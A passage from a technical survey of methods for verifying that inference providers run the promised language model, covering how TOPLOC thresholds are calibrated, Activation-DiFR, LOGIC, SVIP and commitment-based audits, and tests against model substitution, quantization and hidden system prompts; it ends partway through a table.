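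Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing these data. They report no false positives, but a threshold set above every honest result in a sample can't produce any in that sample. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which compares GPU training runs with a recomputation on a secure processor, treats such a result as a check on calibration, not an estimate of how often the verifier would reject honest work. It gives that estimate for only one run, made with a new random seed after the parameters were frozen.

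### What zero errors can show

Even with thresholds fixed in advance, a sample with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If each honest proof fails independently with probability p, then n proofs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So after n independent trials without an error, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 trials, the bound is 0.15 percent.

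*The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a paper on proving that a language model derives from someone else's, uses the exact form of this bound. Its test gave no false positives on 100 calibration responses, but the paper calculates the threshold using the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate instead of zero. At 95 percent confidence, that limit is 2.95 percent.

Proofs aren't independent, though. The 33 proofs for a 1,000-token answer come from the same prompt, GPU and kernels, so whatever causes an error in one may cause errors in the others. If 100 such answers produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.09 percent when all 3,300 proofs count as separate trials, but 3 percent when each answer counts as one. For a GPU that nobody has tested, each tested configuration counts as one trial. Zero failures in five configurations would leave an upper bound of 45 percent, even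 if the five were a random sample of all configurations, which they never are.

Repeating the same tests doesn't help much either. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a tool that calculates how much error a correct GPU program can make on a given input. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs. If these were independent trials, the rule of three would put the false alarm rate below 1 in 11,000. But Shi points out that a fixed input produces fixed rounding errors on real hardware, so a probability of error doesn't describe how often errors occur over repeated runs.

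Having more proofs per answer also means that each proof needs a lower false positive rate. If a verifier rejects an answer when any of its 33 proofs fails, the false positive rate per proof must be below about 3 in 100 million to keep false rejections under one in a million honest answers. Showing this would take about 100 million independent honest proofs with no false positives.

Another way to set a threshold is to model how quickly large errors become rare and extrapolate. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) does this for a test that looks for faults in bf16 matrix multiplications. Each multiplication involves 4,096 comparisons, so a false positive rate of one in a million per multiplication requires about 2.4 in 10 billion per comparison. The paper fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest honest errors and reads the threshold off the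 fitted curve. By the paper's own account, this model was chosen because it is standard and "not because it fits these data". The calculation also assumes that the 4,096 comparisons are independent. The same method could turn TOPLOC's margin between 28 and 38 mismatches into an estimated error rate, but the estimate would be only as reliable as the assumed curve.

### The SYNTHETIC-2 run

In a much larger test in July 2025, Prime Intellect used 1,253 GPUs lent by outside contributors to generate four million reasoning samples, which an updated version, TOPLOC v2, checked. The GPUs ranged from consumer 3090s and 4090s to data-center H200s. Some models were too large for one machine, so each machine in a group ran a few layers and passed its activations to the next. The verifier first checked the last machine's output and accepted the whole group's work if that output passed. If the output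 failed, the verifier replayed the stages one by one to find the first faulty machine and "slash" its operator, a penalty that usually means losing a deposit.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) gives a false positive rate of 0.000925 percent, which is 37 slashes divided by 4 million samples. This calculation treats every slash as a mistake, so the true rate was lower if some were for cheating or broken GPUs. It also treats every sample as checked. If the verifiers checked only some of them, the rate among those was higher. For contributors, the 37 slashes amount to one for every 34 GPUs, but the announcement doesn't break them down by machine.

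The run is still good evidence that TOPLOC can work on a mixed set of GPUs without constant false alarms. But the announcement doesn't give v2's thresholds, so nobody can credit the result to the values 38, 10 and 8. The run also provides no evidence about false negatives, because nobody knows how many of the accepted samples were dishonest.

### Choosing the error rate first

Karvonen and colleagues calibrate their detectors by choosing a false positive rate and finding the threshold that produces it. For each of three models, they generated answers to 2,000 prompts on five honest configurations: one H200, four H200s, one A100 and four A100s, all running the inference engine vLLM, plus one H200 running Hugging Face's software. They rechecked all the answers on a single H200 with vLLM and scored each token by how far it diverged from the recheck.

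Karvonen and colleagues process token scores and activation scores the same way. They clip the most extreme scores, average the rest over batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens, and train a classifier on half of the data to separate honest batches from those of a single dishonest configuration. They test it on the other half, allowing it to reject at most 1 percent of honest batches. The clipping point can change the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

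A classifier with a single numeric input is a cutoff on that number. Once the false positive rate is fixed at 1 percent, the honest batches alone determine the cutoff, and the dishonest ones affect only the choice of clipping. The verifier can therefore set a threshold without anticipating every form of cheating.

Unlike TOPLOC's original thresholds, the threshold from this procedure has a stated error rate and is tested on separate data. The separation is only partial, because Karvonen and colleagues split the data by token. Tokens from one answer can land in both halves, and tokens from every GPU do, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle a new GPU. An error rate of 1 percent is also high for automatic penalties, since it would have produced 40,000 false accusations if applied to each of SYNTHETIC-2's four million samples.

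The result also depends on which honest runs go into the pool. Karvonen and colleagues score each token by how strongly the verifier's model preferred another token, given the same random seed. The table shows the 99.9th percentile of these token scores.

| Run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: one H200, vLLM (same as verifier) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Honest: four H200s, vLLM | 0.14 | 0.72 |
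| Honest: one A100, vLLM | 0.12 | 4.02 |
| Honest: four A100s, vLLM | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Honest: one H200, Hugging Face | 0.12 | 5.24 |
| Dishonest: KV cache compressed to 8 bits, one H200 | 1.11 | 1.80 |

For Llama, any threshold between 0.15 and 1.11 would separate the honest runs from the compressed cache. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, two honest configurations scored higher than both the compressed cache and a 4-bit copy of the model, which scored 3.07. The cause is unclear. Runs on one A100 were also much noisier than runs on four, which nobody could have predicted from the hardware.

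Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main pool for this model because the noise was as large as the effect of compressing the cache. They could detect the compressed cache from a few thousand tokens without those runs, but including them made detection difficult. They argue that users have to decide whether such a difference counts as noise, since an honest implementation can change a model's behavior as much as a cheaper one does.

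They also suggest a simpler calibration for practical use. The verifier runs one reference setup, changes it slightly, for example by compressing the KV cache to 8 bits, and tolerates differences up to the size of the one this change produces. This avoids collecting runs from every type of GPU, but it also allows the provider to compress the cache, a way of saving money that a customer may want to rule out.

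### Noise that identifies the machine

TOPLOC uses the same three thresholds for every model and GPU. This is hard to justify because numerical noise isn't random and its size varies. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how far a busy server's token scores differed from those of a deterministic reference run. The largest deviation was 0.52 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.21 for Qwen2.5 7B. The larger Qwen2.5 14B reached only 1.13, so a verifier can't just scale the threshold with model size.

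Noise depends on the input too. Shi simulated correct versions of a bf16 program used in training and looked for the smallest tolerance that accepted all of them. It was 0.00625 for ordinary random inputs and 0.125 for inputs with values close to zero, so a single tolerance for both has to be 20 times looser than the ordinary inputs need. Shi also tried 400 fixed tolerance settings on GPU programs with planted faults. The settings that kept false alarms below 1 percent on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while Shi's tool, which calculates a separate tolerance for each input, caught 50.

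Noise can reveal which machine produced it, which is the strongest evidence that it has a structure. In a small example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026), multiplying two simple matrices and adding up the diagonal should give exactly 1, but in fp32 an A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905. The error depends on how each chip orders and rounds the sum.

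They tested whether these differences show up in ordinary text. They sent prompts designed to produce near-ties, such as yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a rare string of characters, to 30 combinations of four inference engines, six attention implementations and three GPUs (H100, A100 and L4). With greedy decoding, a classifier that saw only the answers identified the engine, the attention implementation and the GPU correctly every time for all three models tested, and 113 prompts were enough.

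That perfect score depends on favorable conditions. Every prompt had the same place in a batch of fixed size, so the classifier mostly had to recognize answers it had seen in training. When Wimbauer and colleagues trained it on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested it on batches of 256, it identified the GPU 97 percent of the time for Qwen2.5 7B, 85 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 68 percent for Qwen3 4B. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, average accuracy at identifying the GPU fell to between 58 and 78 percent, depending on the temperature (how random the sampling is), which is still well above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

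A verifier has access to activations, which should carry a clearer signal than text. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used the scores a model assigns to its tokens or image classes, split into sign, exponent and mantissa much as TOPLOC splits activations. With access to the model, they distinguished GPUs with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy. They couldn't separate the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which has the same generation of circuitry. GPUs that compute alike can share a threshold, which makes calibration easier.

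If part of the difference between honest runs is a fixed effect of the hardware and software, the verifier can account for it instead of tolerating it as random noise. A threshold set for a specific pair, such as an A100 provider and an H200 verifier, only has to cover the noise seen with that pair, while a global threshold also has to cover the differences between configurations. The verifier can reduce the noise further by using the same setup as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much TOPLOC data a classifier needed to detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.999). It needed 0.56 bytes per token with H200s on both sides and 32 bytes per token with an A100 provider.

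Setting a separate threshold for each configuration would achieve little for Llama 3.1 8B, because the honest configurations in the table hardly differ. It could make a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but someone would have to collect honest runs for each configuration and repeat the work whenever an update changes the kernels.

Separate thresholds also require the verifier to know the provider's configuration. A dishonest provider could run a compressed model on an H200 with vLLM and claim to be using Hugging Face's software, which has the loosest limit in the table. The verifier could test that claim with prompts like those of Wimbauer and colleagues if it has reference answers from the configuration the provider named.

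## Other ways to fingerprint a forward pass

TOPLOC keeps only about one in a thousand activation entries, and its verifier must rerun the whole model. Activation-DiFR and LOGIC, two schemes from November 2025, also require a rerun but record different numbers. Other designs don't require a rerun, but the verifier must then either trust a third party or leave most of the computation unchecked.

### Activation-DiFR projects the whole activation

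Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR uses every entry of the activation. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, and each generates the same matrix P from it. P has D columns, one for each entry (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B), and only k rows. Karvonen and colleagues tried k = 2, 8 and 32. The rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other.

For each token it records, the provider multiplies the activation a by P and sends the k resulting numbers, f = Pa. The verifier gets its own activation â from a prefill, computes f̂ = Pâ, and measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two:

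d = √((f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + (fₖ − f̂ₖ)²)

The verifier averages these distances over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a calibrated threshold.

In a small example with D = 4 and k = 2, the rows of P are (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The verifier computes the activation (8, 1, −2, 3), so f̂ = (5, 1).

| Provider | Activation a | Fingerprint f | Distance from f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one rounding step off | (8, 1, −2, 3.015625) | (5.008, 0.992) | 0.011 |
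| Cheaper model | (8, 2, −1, 4) | (6.5, 0.5) | 1.58 |

A scheme that kept only the largest entry would record 8 both times and find nothing wrong.

The projection loses information too. The activation (9, 1, −3, 3) also projects to (5, 1), although it differs from the verifier's in two entries. With 4,096 entries and k = 8, an activation can change in 4,088 independent directions without affecting the fingerprint. A change goes unnoticed only if it is a combination of those directions. This practically never happens by accident, but a provider who knows P could look for such a change.

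### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

Karvonen and colleagues justify the compression with a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Take any n points in D-dimensional space and any ε between 0 and 1. If k is at least a certain constant times ln(n)/ε², there is a linear map A into k dimensions for which every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Au − Av‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖².

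The required k doesn't depend on D. A random orthogonal projection, scaled by √(D/k) to make up for the length it removes, usually works as the map once k is a little above the minimum. In the small case, the scaling factor is 1.41, so the verifier would estimate the distance to the cheaper model's activation as 2.24, compared with a true distance of 1.73.

The lemma guarantees very little at the sizes Karvonen and colleagues use. A common version of the proof requires k ≥ 4 ln(n)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3). Keeping all squared distances among 1,000 activations within 50 percent of their true values therefore takes 332 numbers per activation, but Activation-DiFR sends at most 32.

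It works anyway because the verifier doesn't need an accurate distance for each token. The squared distance estimated from a random projection is right on average, with a relative standard deviation of about √(2/k), or 50 percent for k = 8. Averaging over 32 tokens reduces this to about 9 percent if the differences at those tokens point in unrelated directions. If they all point the same way and every token uses the same P, averaging doesn't help.

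### What top-k selection drops

A cheaper model can alter an activation while barely changing its largest entries. Suppose it shifts 100 medium-sized entries by 0.5 each, while rounding in an honest run shifts all 4,096 entries by about 0.01. If TOPLOC selects none of those 100 entries, its proof does not directly record the change. In Activation-DiFR, each of the k numbers is a weighted sum of all 4,096 entries, with weights of about 1/64. The cheaper model therefore shifts each number by about 0.5 × √100 / 64 = 0.08, eight times as much as rounding does.

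This advantage depends on the cheaper model changing some entries more than others. If it shifted every entry by a similar amount, eight randomly picked entries would be about as informative as eight projected numbers.

The two schemes also differ in that small activation entries cause problems for TOPLOC, while large ones are the bigger problem for Activation-DiFR. The cancellation error that makes TOPLOC avoid small entries, the difference between 0 and 0.00390625, adds at most 0.004 to a Euclidean distance. But one bf16 rounding step just above 256 moves the activation by 2, three times as far as all the other rounding in the example combined. Karvonen and colleagues limit this effect by clipping extreme scores.

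The provider can save bandwidth by recording only some of the tokens. When the provider and verifier both used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, half as much as TOPLOC. It needed 7.25 bytes per token when the provider used an A100, less than a quarter as much as TOPLOC. Anyone can also compare two Activation-DiFR fingerprints directly, which isn't possible with TOPLOC's proofs. A customer without the model could therefore check whether two providers agree, as long as both used the same P and processed the same text.

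### LOGIC compares probabilities

Activation-DiFR requires changes to the provider's software, which has to save and project activations during generation. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a scheme that uses numbers most inference engines can already return. Singh works at Inference.net, which has run a network of up to 10,000 GPUs owned by outside operators, from laptop cards to data-center hardware.

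For each generated token, the provider records the 20 most likely candidates and the logarithms of their probabilities. It rounds each log-probability to the nearest 0.001, sorts them, and stores the differences between neighbors. In the near-tie from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Their log-probabilities are −0.698 and −0.823, so the stored difference is 0.125. After general-purpose compression, the record takes 25 to 31 bytes per token.

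The rounding loses no useful precision. In the second run of the same prompt, "know" had a log-probability of −0.763, so the numerical noise was 65 times the rounding step.

The verifier picks 10 random positions in the answer and recomputes the top 20 candidates at each. This requires the agreed weights and a GPU. Singh counts only 10 single-token passes, but the verifier must also process the text before each position. It then keeps the candidates that appear in both sides' lists and pools each side's log-probabilities for them across the 10 positions, which gives two sets of at most 200 numbers.

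A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the sets. For every value x, it computes the share of each set at or below x, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large between two independent samples from the same distribution. LOGIC accepts the provider if p is at least 0.95. With 200 numbers in each set, this allows a gap of up to about 5 percentage points.

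This is an unusual use of a p-value, because two independent samples from one distribution would fail the rule about 95 percent of the time. Honest providers pass because the verifier recomputes the same log-probabilities rather than drawing an independent sample, so the two sets nearly coincide. The 0.95 is therefore a cutoff on a distance score, not a confidence level. The gap it allows also depends on the number of positions. A gap of 5 points gives p = 0.96 with 200 log-probabilities in each set and p = 0.27 with 800.

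Pooling also discards the link between a probability and its token. If the provider's model assigned 49.75 percent to "know" and 43.91 percent to "have", and the verifier's model assigned the reverse, the two pooled sets would be identical. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching log-probabilities, which would fall in this case, but the acceptance rule uses only the p-value.

LOGIC covers the model's final matrix multiplication, which TOPLOC misses. Log-probabilities are computed after this step, so they can reveal a change to the matrix. Like LOGIC, TOPLOC also checks generated tokens, although Singh claims that it validates only the prefill.

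### SVIP replaces the second run with a trained test

*SVIP* (2024) is an earlier attempt to let the verifier check inference without running the model. The provider returns processed hidden representations along with the text, and the user checks them with small trained networks.

Before anyone uses the service, a party with access to the real model sets up a proxy task used only for this check. A small labeling model turns each prompt, together with a secret, into a label. A second small network is trained to produce the same label from the real model's hidden representations. If the provider runs a different model, its representations don't match those the second network was trained on, and the two labels disagree. The user needs the small networks and the secret but not the model's weights. The reported rates are under 5 percent for false negatives and under 3 percent for false positives.

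SVIP depends on keeping the secret from the provider, who could otherwise learn to produce the right labels without running the real model. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), a trusted intermediary generates the secrets and distributes them to users. A provider can pose as a user to collect secrets, so the intermediary has to keep replacing them. Users also have to trust that the intermediary isn't working with the provider.

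SVIP needs separate training for each model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) measured a training time of 261 minutes for Llama 2 13B. They also put SVIP's record at 20 kilobytes per token, the size of one uncompressed activation of that model at 4 bytes per number.

### Committing to the whole run before the check

Baser et al. and Anchuri et al. each propose a way to avoid the second run without relying on a secret. The provider commits to its trace, the activations from every layer, before the verifier chooses at random which parts to inspect. The provider then sends those parts with evidence that they match the commitment, and the verifier recomputes only the steps that connect them.

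TOPLOC's verifier cannot use exact commitments because of rounding noise. An exact commitment works here because the verifier checks the provider's own numbers against it, which must match to the last bit, and never has to reproduce it. Numerical noise enters only when the verifier recomputes a step from those numbers, and a tolerance threshold can allow for it.

### TensorCommitments opens selected layers

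Baser and colleagues encode the activations as whole numbers on a fixed scale and fit a polynomial through them, much as TOPLOC does, but they keep all the entries and hide the polynomial in a commitment. The toy polynomial from TOPLOC's encoding, P(x) = 15x² + 5x + 1 modulo 17, shows how this works.

1. Setup. A trusted party picks a secret number, say τ = 3, publishes encrypted powers of it, and deletes it.
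2. Commit. The provider uses those powers to compute an encrypted form of P(3) = 15 without learning τ. This is the commitment.
3. Challenge. The verifier asks for the value at x = 5.
4. Open. The provider answers 10. If this is true, P(x) − 10 is zero at x = 5 and so divides evenly by x − 5. The quotient is 15x + 12, and the provider sends its value at τ in encrypted form. That value is 57, or 6 modulo 17.
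5. Check. The verifier tests whether P(τ) − 10 equals the quotient times τ − 5. The left side is 15 − 10 = 5. The right side is 6 × (−2) = −12, which is also 5 modulo 17. The encryption allows this one multiplication without revealing any of the numbers.

If the provider had claimed 11, the division would have left a remainder, and the provider couldn't have found a value that passes without τ. The real scheme works modulo a 255-bit prime and uses polynomials in several variables, so a long list of activations can be arranged as a grid. Arranging 4,096 values as a 64-by-64 grid cut the time to fit the polynomial from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. A tree of commitments, which Baser and colleagues call a Terkle tree, combines everything into a single 48-byte root.

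A valid opening proves only that the provider hasn't changed its numbers since committing to them. The provider could still have committed to a consistent trace from the wrong model, so the verifier also audits the arithmetic. It picks an entry in a layer's output, and the provider opens that entry and sends the inputs the layer used to compute it. The verifier recomputes the entry with the agreed weights and accepts if the result is within a set tolerance of the opened value. To check that the inputs are the committed ones, it compares the polynomial through them with the committed polynomial at one random point. Two different polynomials agree at so few of the roughly 2²⁵⁵ possible points that one comparison is enough.

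This arithmetic is light enough to do without a GPU, but the verifier still has to hold the weights.

Each audit starts from the provider's own inputs to one layer, so noise from earlier layers doesn't affect it, and the tolerance can be much tighter than one for last-layer activations. The error introduced by a cheaper model doesn't accumulate across layers either. A 4-bit copy breaks the expected relation in every layer, so the verifier can check any of them, but the error in that single layer still has to exceed the tolerance.

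A provider can also alter just a few layers and hope that the verifier looks elsewhere. Baser and colleagues show that an audit catches a change in one layer with probability of at least about

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ],

where p is the probability that the verifier selects the layer, ρ is the share of its entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of entries it samples there. With p = 0.25, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, the probability is 22 percent for one answer and 92 percent over ten answers. For a layer that the verifier never selects, it is zero.

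That last case matters because the scheme audits some layers more often than others. It ranks layers by a statistic of their weight matrices that tends to pick out those with a strong influence on the output, then audits the highest-ranked ones within a fixed budget. A provider who knows the ranking can make its changes in the other layers. To prevent this, the verifier sometimes chooses layers at random, so any layer that fits within the budget has some chance of being audited.

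Baser and colleagues advertise a record of about 2 bytes per token, or 880 bytes for a 512-token answer. This excludes the inputs the provider sends for audits, which can be far larger. An activation of Llama 2 13B has 5,120 entries, and the provider sends the input polynomial as 32-byte coefficients, so the inputs for one token take about 164 kilobytes. An attention step mixes information from all the tokens, so its inputs would take about 84 megabytes for 512 tokens.

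The setup is another weak point, because anyone who kept τ could open a commitment to any value. Several parties can run the setup together, so that all of them would have to cheat to recover τ.

### The random-path test

Anchuri and colleagues use simpler cryptography, and their verifier doesn't need to hold the weights. When the developer releases the model, someone publishes a commitment to its weights, which the verifier has to trust. For each query, the provider then commits to the activations. Both commitments use Merkle trees. The committer hashes each piece of data with SHA-256, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one 32-byte root remains. To open one piece out of a million, the provider sends it with 20 hashes (640 bytes), and the verifier recomputes the root.

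The challenge is a random path through the network. The verifier picks one number in the output, then one of the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and so on back to the input. At each step, the provider opens the chosen activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the chosen activation and compares the result with the opened value.

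Checking unconnected activations at random would be simpler, but Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models appear mostly in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always includes the late layers and ends at the input, which the provider can't alter.

Suppose a network has inputs 1 and 2 and two hidden values. The first hidden value is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, and the second is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A provider who wants the output to be 8 can overwrite the first hidden value with 4.5 and compute the rest correctly. The check on the output passes because 2 × 4.5 − 1 × 1 = 8. The path then continues to one of the two hidden values, and the verifier catches the change only if the path reaches the first one.

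In a layer with N values, one path has a 1/N chance of including a single altered value. For a layer of 4,096 values, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance of catching it. A path through Llama 2 7B takes about 3.4 megabytes, roughly half of it weights, so 2,800 paths would take nearly 10 gigabytes for one answer.

A provider who only wants to save money gains little from this trick, because it still has to run the real model to get all the other values right. Running a cheaper model produces discrepancies throughout the trace. Anchuri and colleagues formally analyze this case, which they call other-model soundness, where the provider runs a different model and commits to that model's true activations. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

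Anchuri and colleagues' treatment of numerical noise is the least developed part of their work. As written, the protocol requires the recomputed activation to equal the committed one, but honest floating-point runs won't always match exactly. They suggest a threshold of 10⁻⁴, based on a three-layer network that classifies irises. That is too strict for a language model in fp16, where rounding alone can change any number above 0.25 by more than 10⁻⁴.

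Their measurements on Llama 2 don't give a better threshold. They feed the two models' activations through the same weights and compare the results, which captures differences accumulated over all the earlier layers. The protocol checks one layer at a time, starting from the provider's own activations, so it may have to detect smaller discrepancies.

The same paper has a second protocol for when two providers give different answers and at least one of them is honest. A referee uses binary search to find the first step where their committed traces differ, so only that step has to be recomputed. A trace of a billion values takes about 30 rounds. But the referee compares hashes, so two honest providers with different GPUs would also disagree, and the search would end at a harmless rounding difference.

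### The designs side by side

The sizes in the table don't all measure the same thing. Those for Activation-DiFR are the sizes it needed to detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the size for TensorCommitments excludes the audits. In the GPU column, "yes" means enough memory to run the model. For Llama 2 13B, Baser and colleagues report that TOPLOC's verifier uses 71 gigabytes and one that compares raw activations uses 25. Both verifiers repeat the same forward pass, and the 16-bit weights take up 26 gigabytes, so the lower figure is probably closer to what TOPLOC requires.

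| Scheme | Size of the record | Verifier needs the weights | Verifier needs a GPU | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | yes | yes | none |
| Activation-DiFR | 0.28 to 7.25 bytes per token | yes | yes | none, apart from calibration |
| LOGIC | 25 to 31 bytes per token | yes | yes | none |
| SVIP | 20 kilobytes per token | no | a small one (1.4 gigabytes) | 261 minutes for Llama 2 13B |
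| TensorCommitments | 2 bytes per token, plus audits | yes | no | none, but a trusted setup |
| Random-path test | 3.4 megabytes per path | no, only a commitment to them | no | none |

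## Which substitutions the fingerprints catch

A fingerprint exposes a substitution only if the change moves the activations further than an honest change of GPU or software does. Replacing the whole model moves them so far that almost any threshold will do. Ong and colleagues generated answers with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and INTELLECT-1, then checked the TOPLOC proofs against the wrong models, with Gemma 2 9B added as a fourth. In all nine pairings, even the closest proof had at least 125 of its 128 exponents wrong, against a limit of 38. When the provider and the verifier ran the same model, the worst proof in this test had 19 wrong. (Gemma never played the dishonest provider. Its vocabulary is larger, so its answers contain tokens that the other models don't have, and the verifier can reject those on sight.)

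A proof made of random numbers would get about 127 exponents wrong, so another model's proof is hardly better than random numbers. In every pairing, the models' largest entries differed in at least 122 of the 128 positions, so the verifier evaluates the polynomial almost entirely at positions where the provider encoded nothing.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) tested substitutes that, unlike these, were designed to resemble the real model. It used a different fingerprint. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, converts the activation from a middle layer into a long list of "features", most of them zero. The provider commits to the 32 strongest features at each token. The verifier opens the commitments at random positions and measures how far the features lie from reference values that the real model produced on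 96 test prompts.

Liu tried 17 attacks on Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and the verifier rejected all of them. In the simple attacks, the provider ran another model and stretched or linearly mapped its activations into the right shape. On Qwen3 1.7B, these attacks scored at least 12 times the threshold. Fine-tuning the substitute to reproduce the expected features lowered the score to 2.8 times the threshold at best. It also raised the substitute's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to 1.55 times its original value. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so the margins depend on how typical those runs were, and they don't carry over to TOPLOC. Still, the results suggest that a small model can't easily imitate a larger one's activations.

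### A hidden system prompt

To test altered prompts, Ong and colleagues had the provider add a system prompt that the verifier didn't know about. They tried three such prompts, ranging from three words to several sentences.

| Hidden instruction | Fewest exponent mismatches, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Advertise a vitamin supplement when asked about health | 95 |
| Avoid talking about homelessness and poverty | 74 |
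| Always praise tacos | 67 |

All three are well above the limit of 38 and the worst honest result of 28. But the provider runs the right weights on mostly the right text, so many of the large entries stay where the verifier expects them. In the closest taco proof, 61 of the 128 exponents still matched.

An addition of about four tokens changes half the exponents, which is impressive. But the instruction applies to every answer, so it should affect the activations throughout. An edit that affects only one detail of the answer may well change them less, and these three prompts don't show the limit of detection.

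### bf16 in place of fp32

Ong and colleagues also report 100 percent accuracy at detecting changes of precision, based on tests comparing bf16 with fp32 in all four combinations. The table shows the worst proof for combinations that should pass the check and the best proof for those that should fail.

| Provider | Verifier | Exponent mismatches | Mean mantissa difference | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
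| fp32 | fp32 | at most 1 | at most 180 | at most 48 | pass |
| fp32 | bf16 | at most 14 | at most 4.4 | at most 2 | pass |
| bf16 | bf16 | at most 16 | at most 6.3 | at most 3 | pass |
| bf16 | fp32 | 0 or more | at least 27,892 | at least 21,683 | fail |

The fingerprints catch a provider that runs bf16 in place of fp32, but not the reverse. The difference is in the mantissas, since both formats have 8 exponent bits and every exponent was correct in the best bf16 proof.

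An fp32 mantissa has 23 bits and a bf16 mantissa has 7, so the fp32 verifier appends 16 zeros to the provider's mantissa before comparing the two. One bf16 step therefore equals 2¹⁶ = 65,536 fp32 steps. Rounding a number to the nearest bf16 value moves it by at most half a bf16 step and on average by a quarter, which is 16,384 fp32 steps. Even if the provider computed everything perfectly and rounded only the final result, the average difference would be 64 times the limit of 256.

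When the provider uses fp32 and the verifier uses bf16, the verifier scales the provider's mantissas down to bf16 precision. The provider's values are then about as accurate as bf16 allows, so the remaining difference is mostly the verifier's rounding error, which the bf16 thresholds already cover.

The asymmetry is harmless, since a provider who runs fp32 for a customer who ordered bf16 has done extra work. But this result is little evidence of whether the fingerprints catch quantization. A provider who advertises bf16 can save money by using fewer bits, and a model with 4-bit weights can still compute its activations in 16 bits. The recorded values then have all their digits, so the verifier has to detect small errors in them.

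### Whether TOPLOC detects quantization

The sources contradict each other on whether fingerprints can distinguish fp8 (an 8-bit floating-point format) from bf16. Ong and colleagues write that they could distinguish them in preliminary experiments, but only by a small margin. They expect reliable detection only when both sides use the same GPU setup and attention implementation.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, are more confident. They used TOPLOC while training a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, for which outside contributors generated practice answers on their own GPUs. They write that the proofs "reliably detect when quantized or malicious versions of the model are used", but they support this only by citing the TOPLOC paper, and Ong is an author of both papers. The contributors used whatever GPUs they had, the setting in which Ong and colleagues expected the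 margin to be too small.

In their review of earlier work, Karvonen and colleagues state that TOPLOC's single global threshold fails to detect quantization. But in their own experiments, the values that TOPLOC records separate runs with 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly after relatively few tokens.

Both statements can be true, because the original check and the experiments use the same kind of evidence with different decision rules. TOPLOC's original rule compares each proof separately with limits set above the worst honest proof. Suppose the mean mantissa difference averages 1.2 steps for honest proofs and 2.2 for proofs from a quantized copy, and individual proofs of both kinds vary by about 1 step around those averages. With the original limit of 10 steps, nearly all proofs of both kinds pass. A limit of 1.7 steps would misclassify about three proofs in ten. If the verifier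 instead averages the 32 proofs from a 1,024-token answer, the variation shrinks to 0.18 steps, and the same 1.7-step limit misclassifies only about one answer in 400.

Karvonen and colleagues make the same kind of change by averaging scores over many tokens and calibrating the cutoff on honest runs. The dispute is therefore mostly about the threshold, and the fingerprint contains more information than the original rule uses. They give no detection rate for the original rule, so how much it misses is still unclear.

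Averaging removes noise that varies independently from proof to proof, but not a constant offset between two types of GPU. If honest A100 proofs also averaged 2.2 steps when checked on an H200, averaging this score over more proofs could not distinguish an honest A100 from the quantized copy.

### How many tokens Activation-DiFR needs

Karvonen and colleagues have the most detailed measurements of quantization. Their three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave answers of up to 512 tokens in nine configurations. Five were the honest ones used for calibration, and four each had one deliberate change:

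- 4-bit weights
- a KV cache stored in FP8
- a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
- a different random seed

The table shows how well the Activation-DiFR distance detects three of these changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the models. In each cell, the number before the slash is the ordinary AUC. The number after it is the AUC over only the thresholds that reject at most 1 percent of honest batches, rescaled so that random guessing still scores 0.5.

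| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
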